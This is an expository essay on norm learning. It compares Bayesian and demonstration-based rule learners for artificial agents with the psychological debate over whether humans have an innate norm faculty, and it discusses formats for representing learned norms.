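The agents live in a simulated orchard, where each apple they eat is worth one point. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirty, so someone has to clean it. Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The researchers listed 68 candidate rules. A prohibition bans certain actions when they would have a certain effect, such as moving when it would put the agent on a square with apples in foreign territory. An obligation specifies a trigger, a result and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps. Many candidates make no sense, such as a ban on moving while facing north.

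A learning agent watches the others and updates its beliefs as follows.

1. For each candidate rule, it works out how good each possible action would be for the agent it is watching if that agent wanted apples and this were the only rule in force. Call this value *Q*(*a*).
2. It assumes that the other agent chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)), so better actions are likelier but not certain.
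3. It multiplies its current belief in the rule by the probability of the action that the other agent in fact took, and rescales the result.
4. Once its belief in a rule reaches 0.95, it complies with the rule itself.

Every candidate starts at a probability of 0.05. Raising that to 0.95 means moving the odds from 1 to 19 to 19 to 1, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of 361. A single choice contributes little. For example, an agent might have two moves that would be equally good without the rule, one of which would break it. Breaking a prohibition loses one point in the experiment, so the rule raises the probability of the permitted move from 0.5 to 0.73. Seeing the agent make that move multiplies the odds by 1.46, so the learner would need to see 16 such choices to reach 0.95.

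In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times. The learner picked up most of the norms quickly, without seeing anyone punished, but its average confidence in the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner reached only 0.4. A farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the learner took these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist. People can usually tell someone who tries to repay a debt and can't from someone who owes nothing.

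The learner also accepted too many false rules. By the end it had found an average of 83% of the five norms, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were correct. A quarter of the way through, 47% of its accepted rules had been correct, though it had found only 25% of the norms. When only one norm was in force, 6% of the rules it had accepted by the end were correct.

Some of these errors are harmless. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is 30% dirty also satisfies a rule to clean it at 40%. The learner updates each rule separately to keep the calculation manageable, so it can't detect that the first rule already explains the evidence for the second. Other errors come from coincidence. The learner often concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because it never saw them do so. But the river rarely got that dirty, because the cleaners kept cleaning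 it.

Bad luck can't explain many of these mistakes. If the learner knew how agents behave without a given rule, and the rule was false, its probability would have at most one chance in 361 of rising from 0.05 to 0.95. Even one such error among 68 candidates would be unusual. The learner must therefore have been comparing each rule with an inaccurate idea of what the agents would otherwise have done, as the observer of the dull lawn does.

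Oldenburg and Tan contrast their 300 steps with the millions needed by earlier *model-free* learners, which adjust their behaviour in response to reward and punishment without a model of how the world works or what others want. The figure of millions comes from earlier work, not from a test in the same orchard. The new learner also started with knowledge that the earlier ones had to acquire, including a fairly accurate model of the environment and of the other agents, and a list of rules that contained all the right ones. It also needs far more computation at each step. The comparison shows how much less experience a learner may need if it already has this knowledge, but not how much it would need to acquire the knowledge.

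Still, the ability to learn from other agents' ordinary compliance is valuable, and language-model agents seem largely to lack it. In *NormGym*, one such agent kept a wrong belief while others made 173 compliant moves that contradicted it, and changed its mind only after it broke the norm.

### Passing rules on, and making them up

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether a community can keep its norms when everyone learns by watching. They put six agents in the orchard and replaced each one with a novice when it died. The ban on eating apples from sparse patches lasted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps.

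This was partly because obligations depended on role. A novice could learn the ban from all five of the other agents, but only two of the six looked like cleaners, so a new cleaner had just one colleague to learn from. Agents also resampled which norms to follow every ten steps, based on how probable they thought each norm was. A cleaner might set off for the river, draw a sample without the cleaning rule, and go back to eating apples, which left its successor with even less to observe. The losses may therefore come as much from this sampling method as from the difficulty of learning obligations.

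In the last experiment, three learners started with no experienced agent to watch, but they still came to agree on norms. One of the most common, a ban on moving when the river is over 55% dirty, apparently emerged in 8 of the 13 runs. In about 6 runs, the agents came to believe that nobody may move while facing east.

Oldenburg and Tan present this as a model of how norms can arise without enforcement. It also shows what can happen when a learner assumes that shared rules exist. If one agent happens to stand still while facing east, another may treat this as weak evidence of a rule and try following it, which gives the first agent evidence in turn. Eventually the agents do behave regularly, and a newcomer who inferred the rule would be right about what the group does. But the regularity arose because each agent mistakenly believed the others were already following a rule.

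### Rules from demonstrations

Scheutz and his co-workers have tried other ways to get explicit rules from behaviour. As Scheutz and Little explain, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) wrote norms in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "at some time in the future" to ordinary logic. Their program searches for a small set of weighted norms that would make an agent following them behave as much as possible like the observed agents. When norms conflict, the agent breaks those with the lowest total weight, for as short a time as possible. The methods have formal guarantees, but were practical only in small worlds.

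Scheutz and Little's own algorithm is much simpler and involves no probabilities. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given situation, the learner records that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it records all of them as permitted. It treats any action it has never seen as forbidden, unless someone tells it otherwise. According to May, people tend to assume the opposite, that an action is permissible unless a rule forbids it.

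The researchers tested this in a simulated supermarket. They trained an agent to fetch a shopping basket, penalising it for violations such as bumping into other shoppers, and recorded 1,000 of its trips. For 278 of the 349 floor squares from which the agent still had some way to go, the learner recorded a single obligatory action, so it then had to practise only where it had a choice. The learner completed the task almost every time from the start, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice rounds to do well. It also committed no violations, while an ordinary learner attempting a full shopping trip could commit more than 50 in a single early round. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning took about 50 hours on the basket task alone.

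This is a good way to keep a machine out of trouble while it practises. But the comparison of speeds leaves out the training the demonstrator needed, and most of the "obligations" are not norms. If the demonstrator always steps north from a certain square, the learner records a duty to step north there, though no shopper would object to a step east. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner takes for obligatory may just be the best one available. This mistake does little harm if the robot only has to fetch baskets, but other shoppers would find it very annoying to be corrected on the same basis.

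A second algorithm infers rules closer to those people would recognise. It compares whole trips, finds the places they have in common, and records what changed between one such place and the next. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Because the algorithm does not account for what shoppers want, it cannot distinguish paying, which is a norm, from putting something in the basket, which is what people come to a supermarket to do.

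The method also works only if the demonstrators never misbehave. If one of a thousand shoppers walked from the shelves straight to the exit, the first algorithm would record this as a permitted alternative to walking to the till. A Bayesian learner would lower its confidence in the rule a little and might attribute the case to theft. However, the first algorithm needs neither a list of candidate rules nor a theory of what shoppers want.

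### What the learner has to know beforehand

A Bayesian learner can find a rule only if the rule is among its candidates. Oldenburg and Tan's learner chose from 68 candidates, which included all five true norms. Outside a simulation, the list would be much longer. If a learner can distinguish 50 features of a situation, and a rule may depend on up to three of them, there are 20,875 possible conditions, not counting the choice of which action the rule concerns. A shorter list makes the work manageable but may leave out the right rule. A library robot with no concept of story hour would see people being quiet on most days and noisy on some, and might settle for a weak rule about quiet. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could be used to generate candidates or estimate which are plausible, since people have already written about so many norms.

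Roles cause a similar problem. Suppose 30 people pass through a hospital door and nine of them disinfect their hands. An observer who can't tell staff from visitors might see only a habit shared by about a third of the population, while one who recognises the uniforms might see all nine staff following a strict rule. The orchard learner had an easier task because every agent's role was visible in its appearance and the candidate rules already mentioned roles.

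Separating norms from self-interest is even harder. Oldenburg and Tan's agents infer a norm when others seem to act against their own interests, so they need to judge those interests correctly. An agent that leaves the last few apples in a patch may be obeying a rule against stripping it, or it may have worked out that the apples will grow back and it can eat more later. In the second case, an observer that underestimated how far ahead the agent plans would wrongly infer a rule.

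Even a learner that avoids all these mistakes learns only which rules people follow, not how strongly they demand that others follow them. In the orchard, the researchers decided in advance that violating a prohibition would count as a loss of one point, so the learner never had to estimate the size of the loss. The main experiments also included no sanctions, which could have shown the learner how much the others minded a violation, though Oldenburg and Tan point out that their framework could include sanctions.

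## Do people have a special faculty for norms, or does ordinary learning suffice?

Oldenburg and Tan programmed their orchard learner to assume that everybody follows one shared set of rules. If children inherit a similar assumption, an artificial agent may need an equivalent before it can learn any norm, as engineers suppose when they add a dedicated norm module to a language model. But if children learn norms with the same abilities they use to learn which foods taste good and which drawers are fun to open, designers could rely on general learning methods and give more thought to the experiences the agent learns from.

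An answer about people would show whether general learning is enough for at least one kind of learner, but it would not fully settle the question for machines. A programmer can build in something that children have to learn, and a machine with far more data than a child has might learn something that children inherit.

### An inborn mechanism for norms

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006), Sripada and Stich propose that people inherit two linked mechanisms. The *acquisition mechanism* picks out behaviour that suggests a local norm, infers what the norm requires, and passes that information to the *implementation mechanism*. It works automatically from early childhood, and people can't switch it off, though it may gradually shut down after adolescence. The implementation mechanism stores the rules, detects violations, and produces motives to comply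 and to punish offenders. Both motives are intrinsic, meaning that people want to comply and to punish as ends in themselves, not only for what they gain.

Suppose a girl often eats with her parents in the cafeteria where diners clear their own trays. On this account, she would notice the pattern and infer the rule even if nobody set out to teach her. She would feel some pull to clear her tray even when no one was looking, and some annoyance at a boy who left his. She would have learned the rule about trays in the cafeteria, but her readiness to find, follow and enforce it would come from her genes.

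Sripada and Stich argue that a special faculty for norms would explain why every known society has norms and why children acquire the local ones so reliably. The rules vary widely. Most societies restrict violence, but the Semai of Malaysia forbid even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America admire displays of fighting. Adults tell children which acts are wrong but seldom tell them to get angry at people who commit them. Yet children who learn that hitting babies is wrong get angry at someone who hits one.

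As evidence that people are motivated to punish, Sripada and Stich rely on an experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2002), in which 240 people played a game in anonymous groups of four. In each of six rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could keep or invest them. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. If all four invested everything, each got 32 units, but a player who kept everything while the others invested got 44. Players could then pay one unit to take three from another player. The groups changed after every round, so a punisher could not benefit if the offender behaved better later. Even so, 84.3% of the players punished at least once, and 34.3% did so five or more times.

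Chudek and Henrich (2011) defend a similar view. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, they define norms as "learned behavioural standards shared and enforced by a community" and hold that the human brain has evolved to be highly sensitive to them. The theory behind this, *culture–gene coevolution*, is that people first passed norms on by learning, and living under norms then favoured genes for minds that handled them well, presumably because people who missed or ignored the rules suffered for it.

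Sripada and Stich leave open how the acquisition mechanism recognises a norm. They argue that punishment cannot be the only cue, because children learn some norms without ever seeing a violation. They point to Carolyn Pope Edwards's records of small children in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and in a classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York, who were often told explicitly and repeatedly what to do. The more instruction children receive, the less we need an inborn mechanism to explain what they know. An engineer who wanted to copy the model would first have to work out how an artificial agent could recognise a norm.

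### Ordinary learning and a "cognitive gadget"

Heyes accepts that norms are universal and important, and that normative behaviour appears early, but she denies that this is evidence of an inborn mechanism. Reading is important in many societies, but it was invented too recently for people to have evolved a mechanism for it. Norms could be universal because societies with the same general abilities faced similar problems and found roughly similar solutions. Early development would be evidence of inheritance only if children showed an ability before they had enough information to learn it. Noam Chomsky made this "poverty of the stimulus" argument about language, but Heyes points out that Sripada and Stich never made it about norms.

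In Heyes's own account, young children comply with norms through general processes that many animals share. They learn to group different movements as "giving", for example, and find that giving often brings a smile or a hug. They also learn by watching what happens to other children, much as rats and birds learn by watching each other. With enough repetition, the behaviour becomes a habit. She gives the example of a Victorian child who learns to stand whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child stands to get attention and smiles. Once standing has been paired with these rewards often enough, the feeling of standing up becomes pleasant in itself, a process called *conditioned reinforcement*.

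This would explain how someone who learned a norm from praise or scolding could come to follow it for its own sake, without a special innate motive. Colombo also proposes that general processes produce compliance, by reducing three kinds of prediction error.

Heyes argues that adults think about norms using a *cognitive gadget*, a specialised way of thinking that each generation learns from the one before. In middle childhood, children begin to represent what other people expect, and they gradually learn to reason about what is required, allowed or forbidden. They build this ability from general reasoning and *mentalizing* (thinking about what is in other people's minds). Conversation with adults and other children drives the process. Genes contribute better learning and memory, attention to faces and voices, and a stronger response to social rewards, all of which help with much besides norms.

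The two sides therefore disagree less about adults than they seem to. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* defends an inborn norm system partly by arguing that it works like fast, intuitive thinking. Heyes can accept that adults think about norms quickly, because deliberate thinking often becomes automatic with enough practice, as driving does, so speed in adults is poor evidence for either side.

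Heyes also emphasises that people confuse what is common with what is right. She argues that if a dedicated mechanism dealt only with what people require, information about frequency should not keep distorting its judgments throughout life. This argument seems weaker than she suggests. Common behaviour is often required, so an inborn mechanism might well use frequency as a clue and make the same mistakes. Heyes objects that a similar defence needs independent evidence about when such mistakes would have been useful to our ancestors, but this does not show that the defence is wrong.

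She also cites Rybicki and co-authors (2022), who found that people use the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms to learn which of two options a group prefers and which of two boxes earns points. This is good evidence that learning about a group can use ordinary reward learning. But the study concerned only what a group prefers, so it is weaker evidence about how people learn what a group demands.

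### Toddlers who protest and infants who punish

Both sides claim the three-year-olds who corrected the puppet Max as evidence. An inherited mechanism for detecting norms might well make children protest after a single demonstration. Heyes thinks the children protested because Max's action was unfamiliar, which felt unpleasant, and because they did not get a reward they had come to expect. In her view, they said "No!" or "must" because they had learned that these "pushy words" make other people change what they are doing. She thinks it unlikely that the children were expressing a norm, since they had seen one person do something once, with no sign that anybody approved.

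The daxing experiments are harder for Heyes to explain by familiarity alone, because Max's announcement changed how much children objected to an equally unfamiliar action. She could answer that the word "dax" led them to expect the action they had seen before, so any other action surprised them. That would probably work, but expecting a particular action to go with a word is already close to having a simple rule.

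Some evidence comes from infants too young to have learned much about norms from what people told them. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, tested 120 eight-month-olds in five experiments. When the infants fixed their eyes on a figure on a screen, a stone crushed it. The researchers report that infants chose to look at figures that had behaved antisocially, and interpret this as punishment.

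But an infant who dislikes a figure and has learned how to make a stone fall on it does not need a norm to do so. Heyes makes the same argument about earlier studies in which infants approached helpful characters more than unhelpful ones, and cites models that reproduce this preference with simple associative learning. Looking at a figure also requires no sacrifice. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) studied 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies and found that they began to punish selfishness towards others only in middle childhood. Inheriting a dislike of nasty characters might make norms easier to enforce later, but the child would still have to learn what the local norms are.

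### Children in eight societies

If people everywhere have the same norm psychology but learn different norms, children in different societies should respond to norms in similar ways, but their behaviour should diverge as they get older. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, with 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults. The participants came from eight societies, including Berlin, Phoenix, Pune in India, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Hadza of Tanzania.

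Each participant could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an anonymous person of similar age. Before choosing, they watched a video in which a local adult talked about the options. In one version the adult said that both options were okay. In another the adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, and in a third the adult said the reverse.

Adults saw only the neutral version. They shared in 54% of cases in the American sample but in about 20% among the Shuar and the Hadza. In seven of the societies, the researchers then asked adults which of the other two videos was more correct. Adults who chose the generous video were more likely to have shared. Whatever their own answer, adults were also more likely to have shared if other people in their society tended to choose the generous video. This suggests that they were responding to a local norm as well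 as to their personal views.

As they got older, children who saw the neutral video chose more like the adults around them. Adults' choices began to predict children's at about age eight and did so reliably from about age ten. In the six societies where children saw all three versions, the generous message multiplied the odds of sharing by an estimated factor of about 4.3, and the selfish message cut them to an estimated little over a third. A model that assumed children develop the same way in every society fitted the data better than one that let development differ between societies.

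An earlier study by House and colleagues also found that children from different societies diverge with age mainly when a norm would require them to give something up. According to the British Psychological Society, American and Aka children became more generous with age, whereas Fijian children became more likely to choose the selfish option into early adolescence. These differences did not appear when children could be generous without giving anything up. So children do not simply become more generous as they mature.

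These results fit Sripada and Stich's division between an inherited mechanism and local rules, and House and colleagues interpret them similarly. But a response can also be universal because people everywhere share the experience that produces it. Children in all six societies had presumably spent years with adults who rewarded them for doing what the adults called right. The videos also stated the norm, so the experiment did not test whether children can discover a norm on their own.

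The age at which children responded reliably to the videos also varied, from four in Berlin and Phoenix to about six or seven in the other four societies. House and colleagues suggest that adults in Berlin and Phoenix may encourage and enforce such behaviour earlier, so young children there do what adults say is right. If so, upbringing affects at least when children start responding to norms. The evidence for any change with age was also modest. Children seemed to respond more to the generous message as they got older, but the uncertainty interval extended to zero, and their response to the selfish message showed no clear change.

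### Punishment outside the laboratory

Fehr and Gächter's players paid to punish people they would not knowingly meet again, but that does not show where the motive came from. Heyes suggests that the players might have expected to meet those people again, or carried over a habit from everyday life, where punishing others often benefits the punisher. Players also know that the experimenter will see what they do. In studies in more natural settings, bystanders in Western populations seldom sacrifice anything to punish offenders when nobody is watching.

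Evidence from smaller societies on whether third parties punish is mixed. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes Singh and Garfield's analysis of 444 transgressions among the Mentawai of Indonesia, in which they found no evidence that third parties punished offenders. Victims were more likely to demand compensation or punishment themselves, and others often mediated. In 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, Wiessner found that third parties often did play an important part, mainly in repairing relationships. These findings count against the idea that bystanders everywhere readily punish at a loss to themselves. Sripada and Stich's claim is harder to refute, because they say only that people have a motive to punish, which other motives may outweigh.

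Other animals punish too. Dominant chimpanzees retaliate against those who steal their food, and wasps, mole rats and fairy wrens attack group members that fail to cooperate. Laboratory rodents will work for the chance to fight. Heyes concludes that the human motive to punish has much in common with animal aggression. But an animal that attacks a thief is defending its own food, and a person may object even when both the thief and the victim are strangers. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that some theorists make such third-party punishment part of the definition of a social norm, and that doubts about whether animals punish in this way have led to scepticism about animal norms.

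A similar gap appears with fairness. According to *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, other primates sometimes object to receiving less than a companion, but it remains unclear whether they ever object to receiving more, as children do. Norms of honesty and promise-keeping seem to be unique to humans. Sripada and Stich could attribute these differences to inherited mechanisms that only people have, and Heyes could attribute them to language and cultural learning, which would be especially plausible for promises. Comparisons between species can reveal these differences without showing which explanation is right.

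### Replies to Heyes

Several researchers who replied to Heyes in print urged her to revise her account, not abandon it. In *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, Birch (2023) objected that she had said too little about feelings, including the pressure people feel to conform. Heyes (2022) agreed in her reply to the commentaries, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, and explained that she had neglected feelings because they were not central to Sripada and Stich's project either. In *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity’s Genes*, Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023) extended her argument from norms to people's tendency to form groups.

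Westra and Andrews broadly supported her but thought that even more kinds of process contribute to norms than she allows. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, they propose a "normative pluralism" that would accommodate several existing theories. This may well be right, but a theory that allows so many processes will be hard to test unless it specifies which one is at work in a given case.

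A harder objection concerns how people began to talk about norms. If children learn to think about norms from adults who talk about what people ought to do, somebody must have started talking that way without learning it from anyone. Defenders of an inborn norm psychology can say that people already had the concept and found words for it. Heyes needs another explanation. This is only a guess, but people may have first used such words as commands, as she thinks toddlers do, and later applied them to everyone.

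Others object that an ability as useful as Heyes's gadget would have become innate over many generations, because evolution would have favoured children who needed less experience to acquire it. Heyes answers with research on fear, which found that snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers do, but that once people are paying attention, they learn to fear either in the same way, and the fear fades at the same rate. Evolution seems to have changed what people notice without creating a separate way of learning about snakes. This shows that evolution need not produce a special learning mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether evolution produced one for norms.

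### What would separate the two views

Heyes proposes changing what experimenters reward children for before the children meet the puppet. If ordinary reward learning explains their protest, children rewarded for doing the opposite of what an adult does should protest when the puppet copies the adult. Children should also protest less when the puppet's alternative action is as familiar to them as the adult's. If the children are applying a rule, neither change should matter much.

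However, a child who was praised for doing the opposite might think that doing the opposite is the rule, and protest for that reason. The experiment would work better if a machine dispensed stickers and no person showed any approval. If protest still reversed, that would be considerable support for Heyes's explanation. If it did not, the children might be using a rule, but they could have learned to think in rules at home.

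To test this, researchers would need to vary what children hear. Heyes cites findings that children use more words like "must" when their parents do, and that Chinese children reward helpfulness towards others at three and German children at five. But parents also pass on genes, and China and Germany differ in many other ways. A better study would randomly assign some families to talk more about what people expect of one another and why. If their children became better at working out and enforcing unfamiliar norms, that would support the gadget account. Sripada and Stich's view would be more plausible if children who had heard very little such talk developed the same abilities at the same age.

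Another test would be whether people acquire the motive to comply with a rule and the motive to punish violations together. In Sripada and Stich's model, a rule that enters the database produces both. Heyes cites an experiment by Stagnaro and co-authors (2017) in which people who had lived under an institution that punished stinginess gave more afterwards, but did not punish stingy players more. Reward learning could easily produce this result, since the institution had rewarded only giving. The result would count against Sripada and Stich's model only if those people had come to regard giving as a norm, which a future version of the experiment would have to check.

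The most direct evidence for a special faculty would be a difference between how people learn norms and how they learn other things. Researchers could give children two sets of examples, one about what a group demands of its members and one about how a machine works, matched for frequency, surprise and reward. If children needed fewer examples to learn the norm, or generalised from them differently, the cause might still be that people hold their attention better than machines do. To support a special faculty, the difference would have to remain when both tasks were equally absorbing, and it would have to appear in children who had heard little talk about norms.

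## In what format should a learned norm be stored?

Whichever account of human learning is right, an engineer has to decide how a machine should store a norm it has learned. A cafeteria robot might store a sentence about trays, a set of numbers, or a network whose contents nobody can read. The format limits what the robot can later do with the norm, such as telling it to a new colleague or dropping it when the staff take over the job.

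The analysis by Malle and colleagues implies that a record of a norm needs at least six entries: the deontic type, the action, the context, the prevalence, the strength of the demand, and links to other norms. The format must also allow blanks, because each way of learning a norm fills in different entries. For example, a robot that has only heard "you must clear your tray" can fill in the deontic type and something about the strength of the demand, but not how many people comply.

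### What people's norms look like

*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) describes the two experiments that are the main source of the human data behind this list. In the first, 100 people saw pictures of everyday scenes and had a minute per picture to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. Of those who listed permitted actions for a library, 84% named reading, 68% studying and 32% being quiet. The actions named most often also tended to come to mind first.

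In the second experiment, 360 people judged 14 actions for each scene. Seven were the actions that earlier participants had named most often for that scene, and the other seven came from the lists for other scenes. When asked whether an action was permitted, people accepted 97.2% of the scene's own actions, usually in about a second, and 66.1% of those from other scenes.

These results help interpret the prevalence rates that Malle and colleagues cite in support of their format, which ranged from 94% down to 21% for the eight leading prescriptions or prohibitions for a scene. The rates appear to be the shares of participants who mentioned each norm, not the shares of a community who follow it. The difference can be large. Only about a third of participants named being quiet as something permitted in a library, but when people saw the library's seven leading permissions listed, they accepted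 them 99% of the time. If a designer entered 21% as the prevalence of the eighth norm, the robot would operate as if four people in five ignored it.

The other figure is that 95% of the prescriptions people stated were specific to one scene. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle explain in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* that this figure covers the top seven prescribed actions in each of eight scenes, so about 53 of the 56 entries appeared on only one list. For permitted actions the figure was 84%. Yet people accepted two-thirds of the permitted actions taken from other scenes, so most of these permissions evidently applied in several scenes. The uniqueness figures are therefore better evidence of which norms a scene brings to mind than of where each norm applies. The same may be true of prescriptions, though the published comparison concentrates on permissions.

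Context still matters a great deal. In the same data, 91% of people said walking was permitted in the library, and 32% said it was permitted in a boardroom. But a robot that stored every norm under a single scene would have to learn separately not to hit people in the library, in the boardroom and on the jogging path. It would do better to store each norm with the conditions under which it holds, and to keep a separate index of which norms to retrieve in each scene.

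Malle and colleagues doubt that people store these conditions as a long list that must all be true. For example, a library is still a library when it has no librarian. They suggest that an agent could add up the evidence that it is in a certain kind of place and then activate the norms for that place. Or single features could activate norms directly, so that someone giving a speech would activate the norm of keeping quiet anywhere. The second method has the advantage of working in places the agent has no name for.

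Malle and colleagues propose linking norms in a network, where each norm is a node and each link gives the probability that two norms become active together. Strong or widely shared norms would form the core. The network could help an agent recognise which context it is in, since a few active norms would make one context much more likely than the others. The agent would also not have to check every planned step against every prohibition it knows, which Malle and colleagues expect would be far too slow. But these links do not record whether one norm is an exception to another or overrides it, which an agent needs to know when norms conflict.

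### The trouble with "if"

The obvious way to write a norm is as a conditional, such as "if you are in the library, you must be quiet." In classical logic, this is treated as a *material conditional*, which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. It is therefore true whenever the "if" part is false. When there is no fire, "if there is a fire, you must shout" and "if there is a fire, you must not shout" are both true, so this format cannot express that only the first is a norm.

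A material conditional also stays true when someone adds a condition to its "if" part. If the robot must be quiet whenever it is in the library, then it must be quiet when it is in the library and the fire alarm is ringing, so any exception would contradict the rule.

Malle and colleagues refer to another problem, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He does not go. These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that he ought to tell them, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Logicians can remove the contradiction by rewriting one of the conditionals, but the rewritten conditional then follows trivially from another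 statement, when the four should be independent. An agent will meet such cases often, because many norms concern what to do after breaking another norm, such as whispering after wrongly taking a call in a library.

Malle and colleagues instead treat a norm as a relation between an action and a context, written 𝔻(*A*, *C*), where 𝔻 stands for the deontic type. The formula does not become true just because nobody is in context *C*. Olson (2025) uses the same structure in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a dissertation on artificial moral agents. Obl(*b*, *c*) means that behaviour *b* is obligatory in context *c*, and matching operators cover impermissible and optional behaviour. The obligation applies when *c* is the case. Olson does not adopt the rival principle that an obligation applies when its context is itself obligatory. Chisholm's man therefore ought to go, and since he isn't going, he ought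 not to say that he is. There is no contradiction, because the duty to announce a visit never applies.

This solves the first and third problems but not the second. By Olson's definitions, a norm that is active in a library is also active in every more specific situation there, including when the library is on fire. Olson handles exceptions by making the reasoning *defeasible*, meaning that a conclusion holds unless a norm that takes precedence defeats it. The format therefore keeps false norms from being stored, but the agent still needs a separate procedure to decide which true norm prevails.

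Olson also defines a norm with fewer conditions than Malle and colleagues do, as an evaluative judgment of a behaviour, possibly in some context. The definition does not require prevalence or demand, but the formula can include a label for the person or group that believes the norm. An agent can therefore store what one person has said before it knows whether anybody else agrees. The drawback is that one person's private belief that everybody ought to whistle has the same form as a rule the whole town enforces, and they differ only in the label.

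### Can one number hold both type and strength?

Logical operators such as "obligatory" are all or nothing, whereas people distinguish several grades of demand. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest giving 𝔻 a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. A norm is a prescription if its value is above 0.5 and a prohibition if it is below, and it is stronger the further the value is from 0.5. If we convert the ratings from Malle's study of norm words to this scale, "required" comes out at about 0.97, "suggested" at 0.72, "frowned upon" at 0.34 and "forbidden" at 0.02. The scale is also symmetric, because forbidding an action is the same as requiring people to refrain from it. If doing something has a value of 0.1, not doing it has a value of 0.9.

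A single value works for a norm that people agree on, but it works badly when they disagree, because several different situations can produce 0.5. Everyone may think that passengers are free to eat on the bus or not. Half may think that a guest must bring a gift and half that a guest must not, so the average describes a view that nobody holds. Or the agent may know nothing about the norm.

One number can hold the type and strength of a settled norm, but prevalence and the agent's own confidence need separate entries. Malle and colleagues mention a proposal to represent prevalence as a confidence interval around that number, narrow if most people follow the norm and wide if few do. But in an office where nearly everyone pads their expenses and nearly everyone condemns it, an observer could be certain both that the norm against padding is strong and that few people follow it. A wide interval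 would represent the low compliance as doubt about the norm's strength.

### Storing how good the evidence is

Sarathy and co-authors represent the agent's confidence with *Dempster–Shafer theory*, a mathematical theory of evidence. A learner divides its support between a claim and its opposite, and can leave some uncommitted. The *belief* in the claim is the support committed to it, and its *plausibility* is 1 minus the support committed to its opposite. The interval between belief and plausibility represents what the learner doesn't know. It is [0, 1] when there is no evidence and close to [0.5, 0.5] when the evidence is strong but evenly balanced, a difference that a single value of 0.5 wouldn't show.

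In their format, each norm consists of a deontic type (such as obligatory or forbidden), a context, an action and such an interval. Their made-up examples for the context of a library include "quiet is obligatory" at [0.9, 1] and "talking is forbidden" at [0.3, 0.6]. The agent has good evidence for the first norm and only weak, conflicting evidence for the second.

Suppose a visitor wants to know whether readers in this library are required to book a desk. One regular's answer gives 0.6 support to "required" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. Another's gives "required" 0.5 and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. *Dempster's rule*, the theory's original method for combining independent sources, multiplies these amounts. The only product that doesn't support "required" is that of the two uncommitted amounts, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the combined support is 0.8. A third regular's answer gives 0.3 support to "not required".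 The table shows the products.

| First two regulars | Third: "not required" (0.3) | Third: uncommitted (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| "Required" (0.8) | contradiction: 0.24 | "required": 0.56 |
| Uncommitted (0.2) | "not required": 0.06 | uncommitted: 0.14 |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the remaining amounts by 0.76 so that they add up to 1. This leaves 0.74 for "required", 0.08 for "not required" and 0.18 uncommitted. The belief that booking is required is therefore 0.74, and its plausibility is 0.92. Neither number measures how much the other readers would mind if the visitor sat down without booking, so a graded demand would have to go in a separate entry.

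A learner using the theory can also store ambiguous statements. "You don't have to wear shoes" could mean that shoes are optional or that they are forbidden. Olson's learner assigns its support to the pair of possibilities as a whole until evidence distinguishes them.

However, Olson points out two faults in Dempster's rule. It counts repetition as new evidence. If the second regular had merely repeated what the first one said, the rise from 0.6 to 0.8 would be unjustified, and five repetitions of the first statement would raise the support to 0.99. The rule also lets a source that leaves nothing uncommitted completely override a less certain source that contradicts it. Olson's modified rule always leaves a little doubt and does not count the same testimony twice. To apply it, the agent must remember which statements went into each estimate, so it can't store only the final interval.

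Sarathy and colleagues' learning algorithm takes a weighted average of the earlier interval and what the new evidence implies, instead of using Dempster's original rule. This changes what the interval means. It settles around the share of people who endorse the norm, whereas under Dempster's rule, agreement among sources pushes belief towards certainty that a norm exists.

They tested the algorithm on the human judgments about permitted actions, with two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. The first agent always knew which room it was in. The second was unsure near the doorway and counted its observations there towards both rooms. In the experiments, 42% of people had said that talking was permitted in the library. The first agent's interval for that proportion was [0.27, 0.64]. The second agent's was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but does not contain 0.42. An agent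 with a lot of evidence can therefore have a narrow interval even when it has assigned some of that evidence to the wrong context.

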